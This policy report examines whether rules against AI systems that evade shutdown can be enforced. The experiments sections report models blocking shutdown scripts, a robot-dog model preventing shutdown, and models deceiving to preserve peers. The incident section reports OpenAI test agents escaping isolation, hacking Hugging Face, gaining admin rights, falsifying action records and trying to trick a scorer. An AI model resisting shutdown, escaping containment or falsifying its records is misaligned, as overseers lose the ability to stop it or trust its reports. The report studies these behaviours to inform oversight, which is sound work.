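# Restricting AI systems that can evade shutdown: whether rules can be enforced when cheating pays

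## AI systems that evade shutdown, and what enforcing a rule requires

Shutdown evasion is behaviour by which an AI system prevents, delays or escapes an authorised attempt to stop it. Writers on AI safety worried about it well before any system could do it, and since 2025 researchers have measured something close to it in laboratory tests. When members of the US Congress took up the issue in July 2026, American companies still had no obligation to keep a means of switching their models off, according to the BBC's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026).

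Governments have begun to write such requirements, but enforcing them may prove harder than drafting them. A company or state may gain by ignoring a safety rule, and it then has reason to hide that it did. Secretly breaking a rule while claiming to follow it is cheating, and a restriction on dangerous AI systems has to work on parties that would cheat if they could.

### Models, compute and weights

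An AI model consists of numbers called model weights, which a computer adjusts during training until the model gives useful output. The developer is the company or other body that trains the model, and a frontier model is among the most capable of its time. Developers increasingly run models as agents, which means that software gives the model a task and tools, such as a command line, and lets it take many steps without a person approving each one. A single model can run as thousands of agents at once, so an order to stop the model applies to all of them.

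Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. Engineers measure a training run's compute in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it performs. Training a frontier model takes large numbers of specialised chips, which outsiders can count more easily than they can judge the model's abilities. Lawmakers therefore often attach rules to a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies.

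A model's weights are a computer file. Anyone with a copy and the necessary hardware can run the model, and deleting one copy leaves the others intact. The developer of an open-weight model has put the weights online for anyone to download and cannot recall them, so a shutdown order addressed to that developer does not affect the copies on other people's machines.

### Three claims under one name

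Some definitions of resistance to shutdown are much broader than others. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) counts pleading, bargaining, asking for a backup and merely stating a wish to keep running. That suits research on how models talk, but as a legal test it would cover a chatbot that objects and then complies. The definition above therefore applies only if the system causes the shutdown attempt to fail or be delayed, or continues running somewhere else.

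A claim that an AI model evades shutdown can be about its skill, its tendency or a real event, and each needs different evidence. One success in a test built to draw out the behaviour is enough to show that a model *can* evade shutdown. A claim that it *tends* to do so gives a rate, which means little without the task, the instructions and the number of trials. A claim that it *has* done so outside a test needs a date, an operator who tried to stop the system, and records of what happened next. A highly skilled model may never try to evade shutdown, and a model that tries constantly may lack the skill to succeed. Regulators can test for skill and tendency before a release, but they can normally impose a penalty only after a real event.

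Theory gives some reason to expect AI systems to resist shutdown. A system that has been switched off cannot finish its task, so avoiding shutdown is useful for almost any goal. In *The Shutdown Problem*, the philosopher Thornley (2024) defines the problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves that, under conditions that look innocuous, an agent will reliably try to prevent the pressing if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed. One of those conditions is that the agent cares only about results, not about whether it tampered with the button. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) replies that one can reject this condition. He adds that an agent may have several goals, including respect for human wishes, and that these can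 outweigh its interest in staying on. Experiments are needed to determine how strong the tendency to resist shutdown is in real models.

### The shutdown experiments

In the best-known test, published in 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems, which the models fetched one at a time with a command. Partway through, each model received a notice that its next request would run a script to switch it off. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

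When the user's message told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if the task suffered left its rate at 67%, and telling it that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction" lowered the rate to 2%. Developers have since replaced all three models, so these rates can't be used to predict what a current frontier model would do.

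The high rates may reflect something like a drive to survive, or the models may have had conflicting orders to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, with no clear statement of which came first. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, tested these explanations in July 2025. Thorstad reports that resistance vanished in three leading models once the instructions also explained that the way to shut down was to make the next request. It also vanished when the models were told that they were being shut down because a more capable system was going to replace them. A survival drive should have increased resistance in that version, unless the models recognized that the scenario was a test.

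The less dramatic reading, that the models block shutdown because they put the task first, fits these results better. It is less comforting than it sounds, because the off switch still fails, and people who run agents for days on end will not foresee every conflict between the task and a later order to stop. Thorstad gives further reasons for caution: the task involved no serious harm, this was one study of one task, and most of the resistance came from Grok 4. His point about Grok 4 holds only when the models have been told to comply. Without that instruction, the three most capable models each resisted in roughly nine runs out of ten.

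Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a follow-up from February 2026, tested a language model that controlled a robot dog. The dog patrolled a room with a red button labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN". When the model saw a person press the button, it sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown made this rarer in simulated trials but did not eliminate it.

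Fortune (2026) reported on a working paper by researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz, who gave seven models a task that would shut down another model if completed. All seven acted to preserve the other model, and the researchers listed deception and disabling shutdown among the methods used. Self-preservation does not obviously explain this, because the models themselves did not face shutdown. A drive to complete the task does not obviously explain it either, because the models went against their instructions.

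Tests of this kind may be unable to establish a model's motive. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), which has a small model choose between KEEP and STOP in invented scenarios, treats a preference for KEEP as shutdown avoidance within the test, but not as proof of an objective, motive or intention. A rule that depended on a model's motive would require regulators to prove something that researchers cannot yet measure, so it is safer to regulate behaviour.

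### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had reduced the usual safeguards for the tests and intended the agents to work in isolation from one another and from the internet. The agents escaped, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI publicly acknowledged its part on 21 July.

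Two researchers from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates frontier models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

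Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into giving them a pass. METR looked at 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and for about 60 it was the main reason for joining. About 30 mainly wanted solutions or other agents' work. An AI system classified these motives, and the investigators had no time to check its work in detail. The agents had misjudged the scorer, which never ran the check they were trying to fool.

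The attack provides little evidence about whether AI systems would resist shutdown. OpenAI did not know of the attack while it was going on, so its staff never tested whether the attacking agents would obey an order to stop. Agents volunteered to risk or end their own runs to gain information for the others, which is some evidence against self-preservation. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the attack's main coordinators. METR suspects, but does not know, that an outside process ended the runs. OpenAI stopped the evaluations on 19 and 20 July, and the account of the response in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* mentions no resistance from the models.

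The incident does show abilities that a model could use to evade shutdown. The agents left an isolated environment and gained administrator rights over part of OpenAI's research systems. They also learned to falsify parts of the record of their actions. METR found such falsification in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, all of it in small-scale trials. Several agents passed their notes to others as their own runs were ending, so switching off one agent would not have stopped the project.

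There is less evidence about AI systems' tendency to evade shutdown. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the episode as a "warning shot" and accepts that loss of control is now possible, meaning that an AI system could act against its operators' intentions and they could not reliably stop it. The company also found that its models' propensity to break into infrastructure on these tasks can drop more than a hundredfold under the settings that ChatGPT's users get. That comparison comes from the developer and covers only break-ins, not how the same models would respond to an off switch.

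A developer can only shut down the versions of a model it knows about, and OpenAI missed one during the clean-up. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the research model's family was shut down. OpenAI writes that on 29 July they identified one more version, with little traffic, and shut it down too. The company's account does not suggest that a model had hidden it.

### Four steps of enforcement

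A rule that someone might benefit from breaking needs a definition that lets an outsider tell a breach from compliance, a way to detect breaches, proof of who is responsible, and a response that leaves the offender worse off than if they had complied. The July incident was an easy case because it was an accident that its developer eventually disclosed, yet the first three requirements were still hard to meet.

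Drafters defining shutdown evasion have to decide whether behaviour during a test counts. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, excludes structured testing, although the July attack began in a test and ended on another company's servers. A definition that relies on a measured rate of resistance must also fix the instructions the model receives. In Palisade's tests, adding one instruction cut resistance by o3 and GPT-5 from near-certain to almost none, so a developer free to choose the wording could choose the result.

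Detection failed in July, but a lack of warning signs had little to do with it. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, and responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board. According to OpenAI, the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The company also had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but had not applied them to these evaluations. OpenAI believes the monitors' current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Only people inside the company could see any of this, and the public learned of the intrusion on 16 July, when the victim disclosed it.

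Proving who was responsible took even longer. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. It did not find evidence that its own agents might be the intruders until 20 July. The two companies confirmed the link by comparing records, which an unwilling developer could have refused to do. A full inquiry would have to establish much more. According to The Decoder's summary, METR's list of questions includes which models took part, which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people, and whether the behaviour can be traced to particular training runs.

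METR's own investigation covered only part of that list. OpenAI set the investigation's dates, agreed on its scope, and could redact non-public information. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, even though agents running on that model had joined the attack. METR acknowledges that it cannot rule out that the model's analysis was deliberately misleading.

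The response must be large enough to make up for the breaches that go unpunished. Let *G* be the gain from a breach, *d* the chance of detection, *p* the chance of proof after detection, and *R* the loss the response imposes on the offender. For an offender who weighs only expected gain and loss, deterrence requires *d* × *p* × *R* > *G*. If regulators detect half of all breaches and can prove responsibility for half of those, the offender faces the response one time in four, so the loss must be more than four times the gain. If both chances are one in ten, it must be more than a hundred times the gain. Few fines are that large, so a penalty that looks severe can fail to deter if detection is poor.

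### The model and the developer

Either an AI model or its developer may try to evade a regulator's rules, and what restrains one may not restrain the other. A model doesn't pay fines, so if anything can restrain it, it is engineering controls, namely isolation, monitoring, training, and an off switch it cannot reach. A developer can remove these controls because it built them. Developers are restrained instead by law, money, and the risk of exposure, and the evidence against them lies as much in staff decisions and company records as in the model's behavior.

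The two problems also make each other worse. A developer is usually the first to learn that its model has evaded a control. It holds nearly all the evidence and has commercial reasons to play down what happened. A developer that broke a rule on purpose could also blame the model. Outside investigators depend on developers' goodwill. METR acknowledges that its staff worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected judgment calls in drafting and redaction, though they stand by their findings.

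According to the published accounts of July 2026, a company misread its warnings, then linked its agents to the attack and disclosed this a day later. This conduct may have been negligent, but it was not cheating. A developer that found the same evidence and kept quiet would be much harder to catch, especially if no victim had noticed anything.

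## Why developers and states gain by breaking a rule

A developer's gain from breaking a shutdown rule depends on what the rule requires. Building an off switch that agents cannot reach takes some engineering time. A developer that holds back a finished AI model because it failed a shutdown test could lose months of sales and its leading position in the industry, so a developer that expects to fail has a strong reason to hide the result. Most models of this incentive address the speed or caution of AI development in general. They apply to shutdown rules to the extent that complying takes time that rivals could use.

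### One firm and one regulator

Deterrence depends, as before, on the gain *G*, the penalty and the chance of getting caught. If *F* is the penalty and *p* now covers that whole chance, from detection through to proof, a firm complies if

*pF* ≥ *G*.

A heavier penalty can make up for poor detection, but when the gain from breaking the rule is larger than the penalty, no rate of detection deters the firm, because the probability of being caught, *p*, never exceeds 1. The firm can then treat the fine as a fee. To deter it, the regulator has to raise the penalty, which the law usually caps, or take away the gain, for example by forcing the model off the market.

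The possible gains are very large. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. If a head start won by cheating added 1% to the value of a $2 trillion company, the gain from cheating, *G*, would be $20 billion. If the company had a one-in-four chance of getting caught, the penalty would have to reach $80 billion to offset that gain.

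A rule that delays a model's release also cuts the developer's income without cutting its costs to match, because the developer has to pay for its data centres whether or not the model is on sale.

### Lost customers and liability

A firm may have reasons to obey even if no regulator is watching. An unsafe model can cause an accident, after which customers leave and victims sue. If a breach raises the chance of an accident by *a*, and an accident costs the firm *L*, the condition for compliance becomes *pF* + *aL* ≥ *G*. In an industry where one disaster can ruin a company, *aL* may provide most of the deterrence.

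AI is probably not yet such an industry. Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official quoted in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), says the public tolerates significant AI failures but not airline crashes. *L* is also limited because a firm can't lose more than it owns. Once an accident is bad enough to bankrupt the firm, further harm to other people adds nothing to its expected loss. The economist Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses the term "hazard externality" for the part of the danger that a developer creates but does not bear. In the worst outcomes, including a catastrophic loss of control, nearly all of the harm would fall on people other than the developer.

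Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the market rewards caution more than people realise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He writes that once a few had done so, those companies became much more interested in the practices, and that something similar sometimes happens with customers. Amodei has an obvious interest in saying this, but the mechanism is plausible for practices that outsiders can see. It gives developers no reason to keep a rule they can break secretly, since recruits and customers can't react to a breach they don't know about.

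### Two rivals

A firm with a competitor also has to consider what the competitor will do. Game theorists label a player's four possible payoffs *T* (temptation) if it cheats while the other complies, *R* (reward) if both comply, *P* (punishment) if both cheat, and *S* (the sucker's payoff) if it complies while the other cheats. The ranking of these payoffs determines what a rule has to achieve.

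| Game | Order of payoffs | What would bring about restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | *T* > *R* > *P* > *S* | A penalty large enough to cancel the temptation |
| Assurance game | *R* > *T* ≥ *P* > *S* | Good evidence that the other side is complying |
| Deadlock | *T* > *P* > *R* > *S* | A change in what the players stand to gain or lose |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player prefers to cheat whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both complied. In an assurance game, each player prefers to comply as long as the other does, and cheats only out of fear that the other will. Inspectors with no power to punish could be enough to keep both players complying in an assurance game, but their reports would not change what either player does in a prisoner's dilemma played once.

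Players in a Deadlock prefer the race to mutual restraint. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) used payoffs of this kind for each round: 2.4 for being unsafe alone, 2 each if both were unsafe, 1 each if both were safe, and 0.6 for being safe alone. Unsafe players also ran a growing risk of losing everything by the end. Over the whole race, two safe players could expect 59 points each, while two unsafe players could expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. Mutual safety is therefore better for both once the risk passes about 13%. Below that, the players face no dilemma, and a regulator who wanted restraint would be working against both players' interests.

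### Repeated play and hidden rounds

Developers meet the same rivals again and again, which makes cooperation easier. Suppose that both comply until one of them sees the other cheat, after which both cheat for good. Let *δ*, between 0 and 1, be the weight a player puts on the next round compared with this one. A player that always complies gets *R* in every round, worth *R*/(1 − *δ*) in total. One that cheats gets *T* once and *P* from then on, worth *T* + *δP*/(1 − *δ*). Compliance is at least as good if

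*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the right-hand side is 2/4, so a player that values the next round at least half as much as the present one has no reason to cheat.

That result assumes that the other side finds out after one round. If cheating stays hidden for *k* rounds, the cheat collects *T* in each of them before the punishment starts, and the condition becomes

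*δ*<sup>*k*</sup> ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

For *k* = 4 the same payoffs require *δ* to be about 0.84, and for *k* = 12 about 0.94. Slow detection thus has much the same effect as impatience. A lab that expects to train and release a model before anyone inspects it expects to break the rule for several rounds without being punished.

Cheating is harder to deter if a hidden lead can become decisive, because the punishment then never comes. Suppose a cheat has a chance *w* of winning outright by the time the other side notices, in which case it keeps getting *T* forever. The left-hand side of the condition shrinks to *δ*<sup>*k*</sup>(1 − *w*). With the payoffs above and *w* = 0.2, four hidden rounds require *δ* to be about 0.89. At *w* = 0.5 or more, no amount of patience is enough. This is why Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*,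 want reliable warning signs that appear before the offender has gained any meaningful advantage.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of an AI race, in which *n* teams compete only once to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI then works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. A high *μ* means that skill matters more than risk-taking.

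The trade of safety for speed is easiest to follow when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and its AI is now more dangerous in those cases, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The gain equals the loss at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), so teams choose that level of safety, or full safety if it exceeds 1.

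The model's formulas give these probabilities of disaster when *μ* = 2:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In this model, more teams and more enmity usually make the race more dangerous. Knowing rivals' capabilities also raises the risk on balance, because although a team that knows it is far ahead can be careful, one that sees a rival close behind cuts its safety to stay in front. But when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, adding teams lowers the risk, because a weak and reckless team is less likely to win. With low enmity and a low *μ*, making every team's capability public can also be safer than each team knowing only its own.

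The race leaves the teams themselves worse off. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which restates the model to study a pledge to share extraordinary profits, gives a formula for each team's expected payoff. With two teams, full enmity and full information, each team gets about 0.29, compared with 0.5 if both chose full safety. Both teams would therefore gain from an enforceable rule, although each would be tempted to break it once it was in place.

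### What later models change

*Racing to the Precipice* finds that more knowledge means more danger, but this doesn't necessarily count against inspection, because the teams in its model can't make agreements and can respond to what they learn only by cutting safety. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy could stop teams from building the trust that an agreement needs.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let rivals watch each other and react. Two firms choose their speed of development at every moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both are exposed to a disaster that would end their profits. Call the effective rate of disaster *λ*. Let *α* be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and *g* the speed of safety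 research as a fraction of top development speed. The results fall into three bands:

- If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), both firms earn more by racing, and they race.
- If *λ* lies between that figure and (1 − *g*)*α*, racing and joint restraint can each sustain themselves.
- If *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, racing at every stage is no longer an equilibrium, and restraint is.

With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = ½, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. In the middle band, a firm would gain by racing if its rival always held back, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Restraint survives because the rival would see the breach and start racing too. In an example with *λ* = 0.9, a leader facing a rival set on racing gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it slows down and 0.3448 if it races. This tiny difference is enough to keep both firms in a race that both would rather avoid.

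Hidden progress matters most in this middle band. When the firms can see only each other's released models, they hold back only if the lag between building a model and releasing it is short enough. A firm that speeds up in secret keeps the lead it built during the lag, even after its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance by hosting outside evaluators. Openness cannot produce restraint in the lowest band, and firms in the highest band hold back however long the lag is, so the value of inspection depends on how dangerous the firms believe the technology to be.

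Other models differ over who bears the danger. *To regulate or not* (2019) assumes that safe developers pay an extra cost and move more slowly, while a developer that skips precautions bears the resulting risk itself, as in the argument about lost customers and liability. Gan instead assumes that a catastrophe at any one lab destroys what every lab has at stake. In his baseline, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts in every field, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Applying the same limit to the share of computing power each lab spends on capability research extends the period to 69 months and cuts the probability to about 4%. Requiring every lab to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, up from 5%, lowers the probability only to about 54%.

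Gan took the 18 months and the 75% as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that racing labs would behave as the scenario describes. The model therefore shows how much of the danger a common rule might remove if labs are racing, not whether they are. It also shows that restraint by one lab achieves much less, because its rivals slow down only part of the way. Gan also finds that labs would slow to the coordinated pace if all of them published their findings at once. This is consistent with *Racing to the Precipice*, because teams in that model learn how far along their rivals are but don't get their technology. When everyone shares the technology itself, nobody can get ahead.

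### What the labs' words and actions reveal

Leaders of the main developers have said several times that they would slow down if others did. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) lists two such statements. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too. In February, Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did the same. The list comes from a politician campaigning for a moratorium, but later statements agree with it. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes an Anthropic essay in which the company says it expects to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably do so. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that when Amodei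 called for slower development on 12 September, Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Hassabis all endorsed the idea within nine hours.

Taken at face value, these statements describe the preferences of players in an assurance game. But a player in a prisoner's dilemma would say the same thing, because it also prefers joint restraint to a joint race, even though it would do better still if only its rivals slowed down. The statements are therefore decent evidence against Deadlock but do little to separate the other two games. A company in the lead has a further motive to support a general slowdown, which could preserve its position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and questions whether the industry should police itself. David Sacks, an adviser to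 President Trump, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their proposal would look like a bid for favourable regulation.

Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence. In 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with extreme risks from technology, asked labs to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. Felstead attributes this to each lab's lack of confidence that the others would follow. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further by unilaterally committing Anthropic to give outside evaluators access like that of employees. Altman said OpenAI would do the same. This step makes cheating easier to detect and slows development only slightly. Amodei's other two steps, limits on the pace of progress within democracies and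 then worldwide, depend on rivals and governments.

On 30 November Anthropic also accepted a small limit on its speed. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and that the company also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. They may well be inadequate for safety, but the gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 suggests how much more restraint the company would accept if its competitors had to match it. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors apparently did not expect this much restraint to hurt the company much.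 One morning's trading is weak evidence of how they would react to a year's delay.

There is also evidence of labs putting speed first. In September 2026 the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. But OpenAI also put off its stock-market listing until, in Altman's words, it could "make confident safety decisions". The dismissed warnings show how a company can override its staff when outsiders don't know what they said, though neither case involves cheating.

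The labs can't easily turn their conditional promises into a contract. US antitrust law treats many agreements between competitors to limit output as illegal whatever their purpose, and Felstead argues that a court might see a joint pause that way. The features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and consequences for defectors, would also prove that an agreement existed. The companies have instead signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, a set of voluntary commitments to controls and audits. Gan observes that it contains no penalties and no limit on speed. *F*, as defined above, is therefore zero, apart from whatever embarrassment a breach would cause.

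### States

A state that breaks an international rule faces no regulator above it, so *F* is whatever other states can impose. For the leading AI powers, that depends on bargaining between the United States and China. The state's potential gains are military and political as well as commercial. For this reason, Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, since Chinese projects would pull ahead beyond that point. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind a rival.

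Whether states face a prisoner's dilemma depends largely on how much they think the winner would gain. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) assigns a country a payoff of 1 for winning safely and 1 − *W* for losing safely, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage, and sets the safety of a country that races at 0.85. For simplicity, assume this means a 15% chance of a disaster that leaves everyone with a payoff of 0. If two equal rivals both hold back, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 1 − *W*/2. A country that races in secret can expect at most 0.85, even if it is certain to win, so cheating is better than holding back only if *W* is greater than 0.3. Below 0.3, the two countries are in an assurance game, and a moratorium that each could verify would serve both. Above 0.3, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and at *W* = 1 a cheat that is certain to win can expect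 0.85 instead of 0.5.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, dispute the view that racing is each state's best choice whatever the other does. They argue that racing raises several risks at once, that its advocates may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that when one country races, its opponents become more likely to race too. If they are right, better information about the dangers could partly replace a penalty. But governments act on their own estimate of *W*, and a government that expects the first superhuman AI to settle the balance of power permanently will set *W* close to 1.

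## How the rules define what is restricted

A developer that finds a gap in a rule's wording can avoid the rule without breaking it. To restrict AI systems that evade shutdown, lawmakers can ban systems with a dangerous capability, attach consequences to dangerous behaviour, require a working off switch, or regulate every model trained with more than a set amount of compute. Most bills combine these approaches, and each approach requires the regulator to prove something different.

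| Approach | What the regulator has to prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Ban a capability | The system can do the forbidden thing | A model may fail a test only because the testers didn't draw the ability out |
| Penalise a behaviour | The system did it, on a known date and outside any exempt setting | The developer holds the records |
| Require an off switch | The switch is missing or doesn't work | A switch that works in a drill may fail against a model that resists |
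| Set a compute threshold | Training took more than the stated amount | Compute is only loosely related to danger |

### Bans on a capability

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the most sweeping capability ban in September 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), defines superintelligence in two ways. The first is a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second is a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government.

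Neither definition gives a regulator much to measure. Frontier models already beat most people at mathematics and programming, so a court would have to decide how many such fields count as a broad range. Nobody can safely test whether a system could overthrow a government, so regulators would have to infer the answer from lesser abilities.

The bill also directly bans systems with some of those lesser abilities. It lists six "precursor" characteristics and prohibits anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays any of them, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), a critical article in a libertarian magazine. The first characteristic is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions others, including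 the capacity to deceive humans and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

A regulator could test for these traits, but today's models may already have them. Reason points out that the sponsors' own press release described current models as able to hack into computers and automate research, both of which are on the list. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and it may not, but if the sponsors have described current models correctly, it would outlaw the main products of every leading developer. A regulator could then easily prove a breach, but would find it harder to decide which of many breaches to pursue.

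The sponsors have described the treatment of shutdown evasion in two ways. Their announcement of 3 September, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, includes systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands" in the ban. In the summary, a new federal agency supervises the removal of such capabilities. A developer that discovers the ability in a finished model would immediately be in violation of a ban, but a removal duty would let it keep the model while it works on the problem.

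It may not be possible to literally remove a model's ability to evade shutdown. The models in Palisade Research's tests blocked a shutdown script with ordinary command-line skills, and the agents in the July 2026 incident used the hacking skills that OpenAI was trying to measure. A model without those skills would be a much worse programmer. Training can more plausibly reduce a model's *tendency* to use its skills against an off switch. A regulator enforcing a removal duty would then need to standardize the test's instructions, as with any measured rate, and keep the developer from training the model just to pass that test.

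### Definitions of bad behaviour

A rule about behaviour avoids the argument over what a system *could* do, but it needs to define the forbidden conduct narrowly enough to exclude ordinary software faults. The earliest of the current federal bills lacks such a definition.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, S. 2938, in September 2025. It lists seven criteria for a loss-of-control scenario, and meeting any one is enough. They include subverting a shutdown mechanism, but also behaving contrary to instructions, deviating from operators' rules and operating beyond the intended scope, so a chatbot that replies in English when told to answer in French meets the definition. The bill separately defines "scheming behavior" as deceiving designers or operators, including any attempt, successful or not, to subvert oversight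 or shutdown.

This breadth does little harm in S. 2938, because no penalty depends on an incident. The bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and use the definitions to decide what data to collect. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. The department could prove a breach by showing only that a developer had refused or had released a model without taking part. The same definitions would not work in a law that punished each incident, because every developer would break it daily.

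Another House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, is narrower. Developers would have to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has happened. The term covers loss of control of a frontier model, which the definitions section does not explain. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring or controls, but only if this shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A regulator would therefore have to prove both the deception and the increased risk.

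### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The draft's main requirement would be that a company keep the technical means to stop a model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down.

The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. The department would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, as well as milder steps than a full shutdown, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability or moving a service that depends on the model to a backup. These steps make the duty more practical, since officials may hesitate to switch off a system that hospitals or power companies rely on.

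This is probably the easiest of the four kinds of rule to check. An inspector can time a demonstration without determining the model's goals or capabilities. But the draft sets no time limit for a shutdown and does not require the switch to be inaccessible to the model. In July the agents gained administrator rights over part of OpenAI's research systems, so a model might be able to disable a switch that engineers can operate in a drill. CISA could fill both gaps in its rules.

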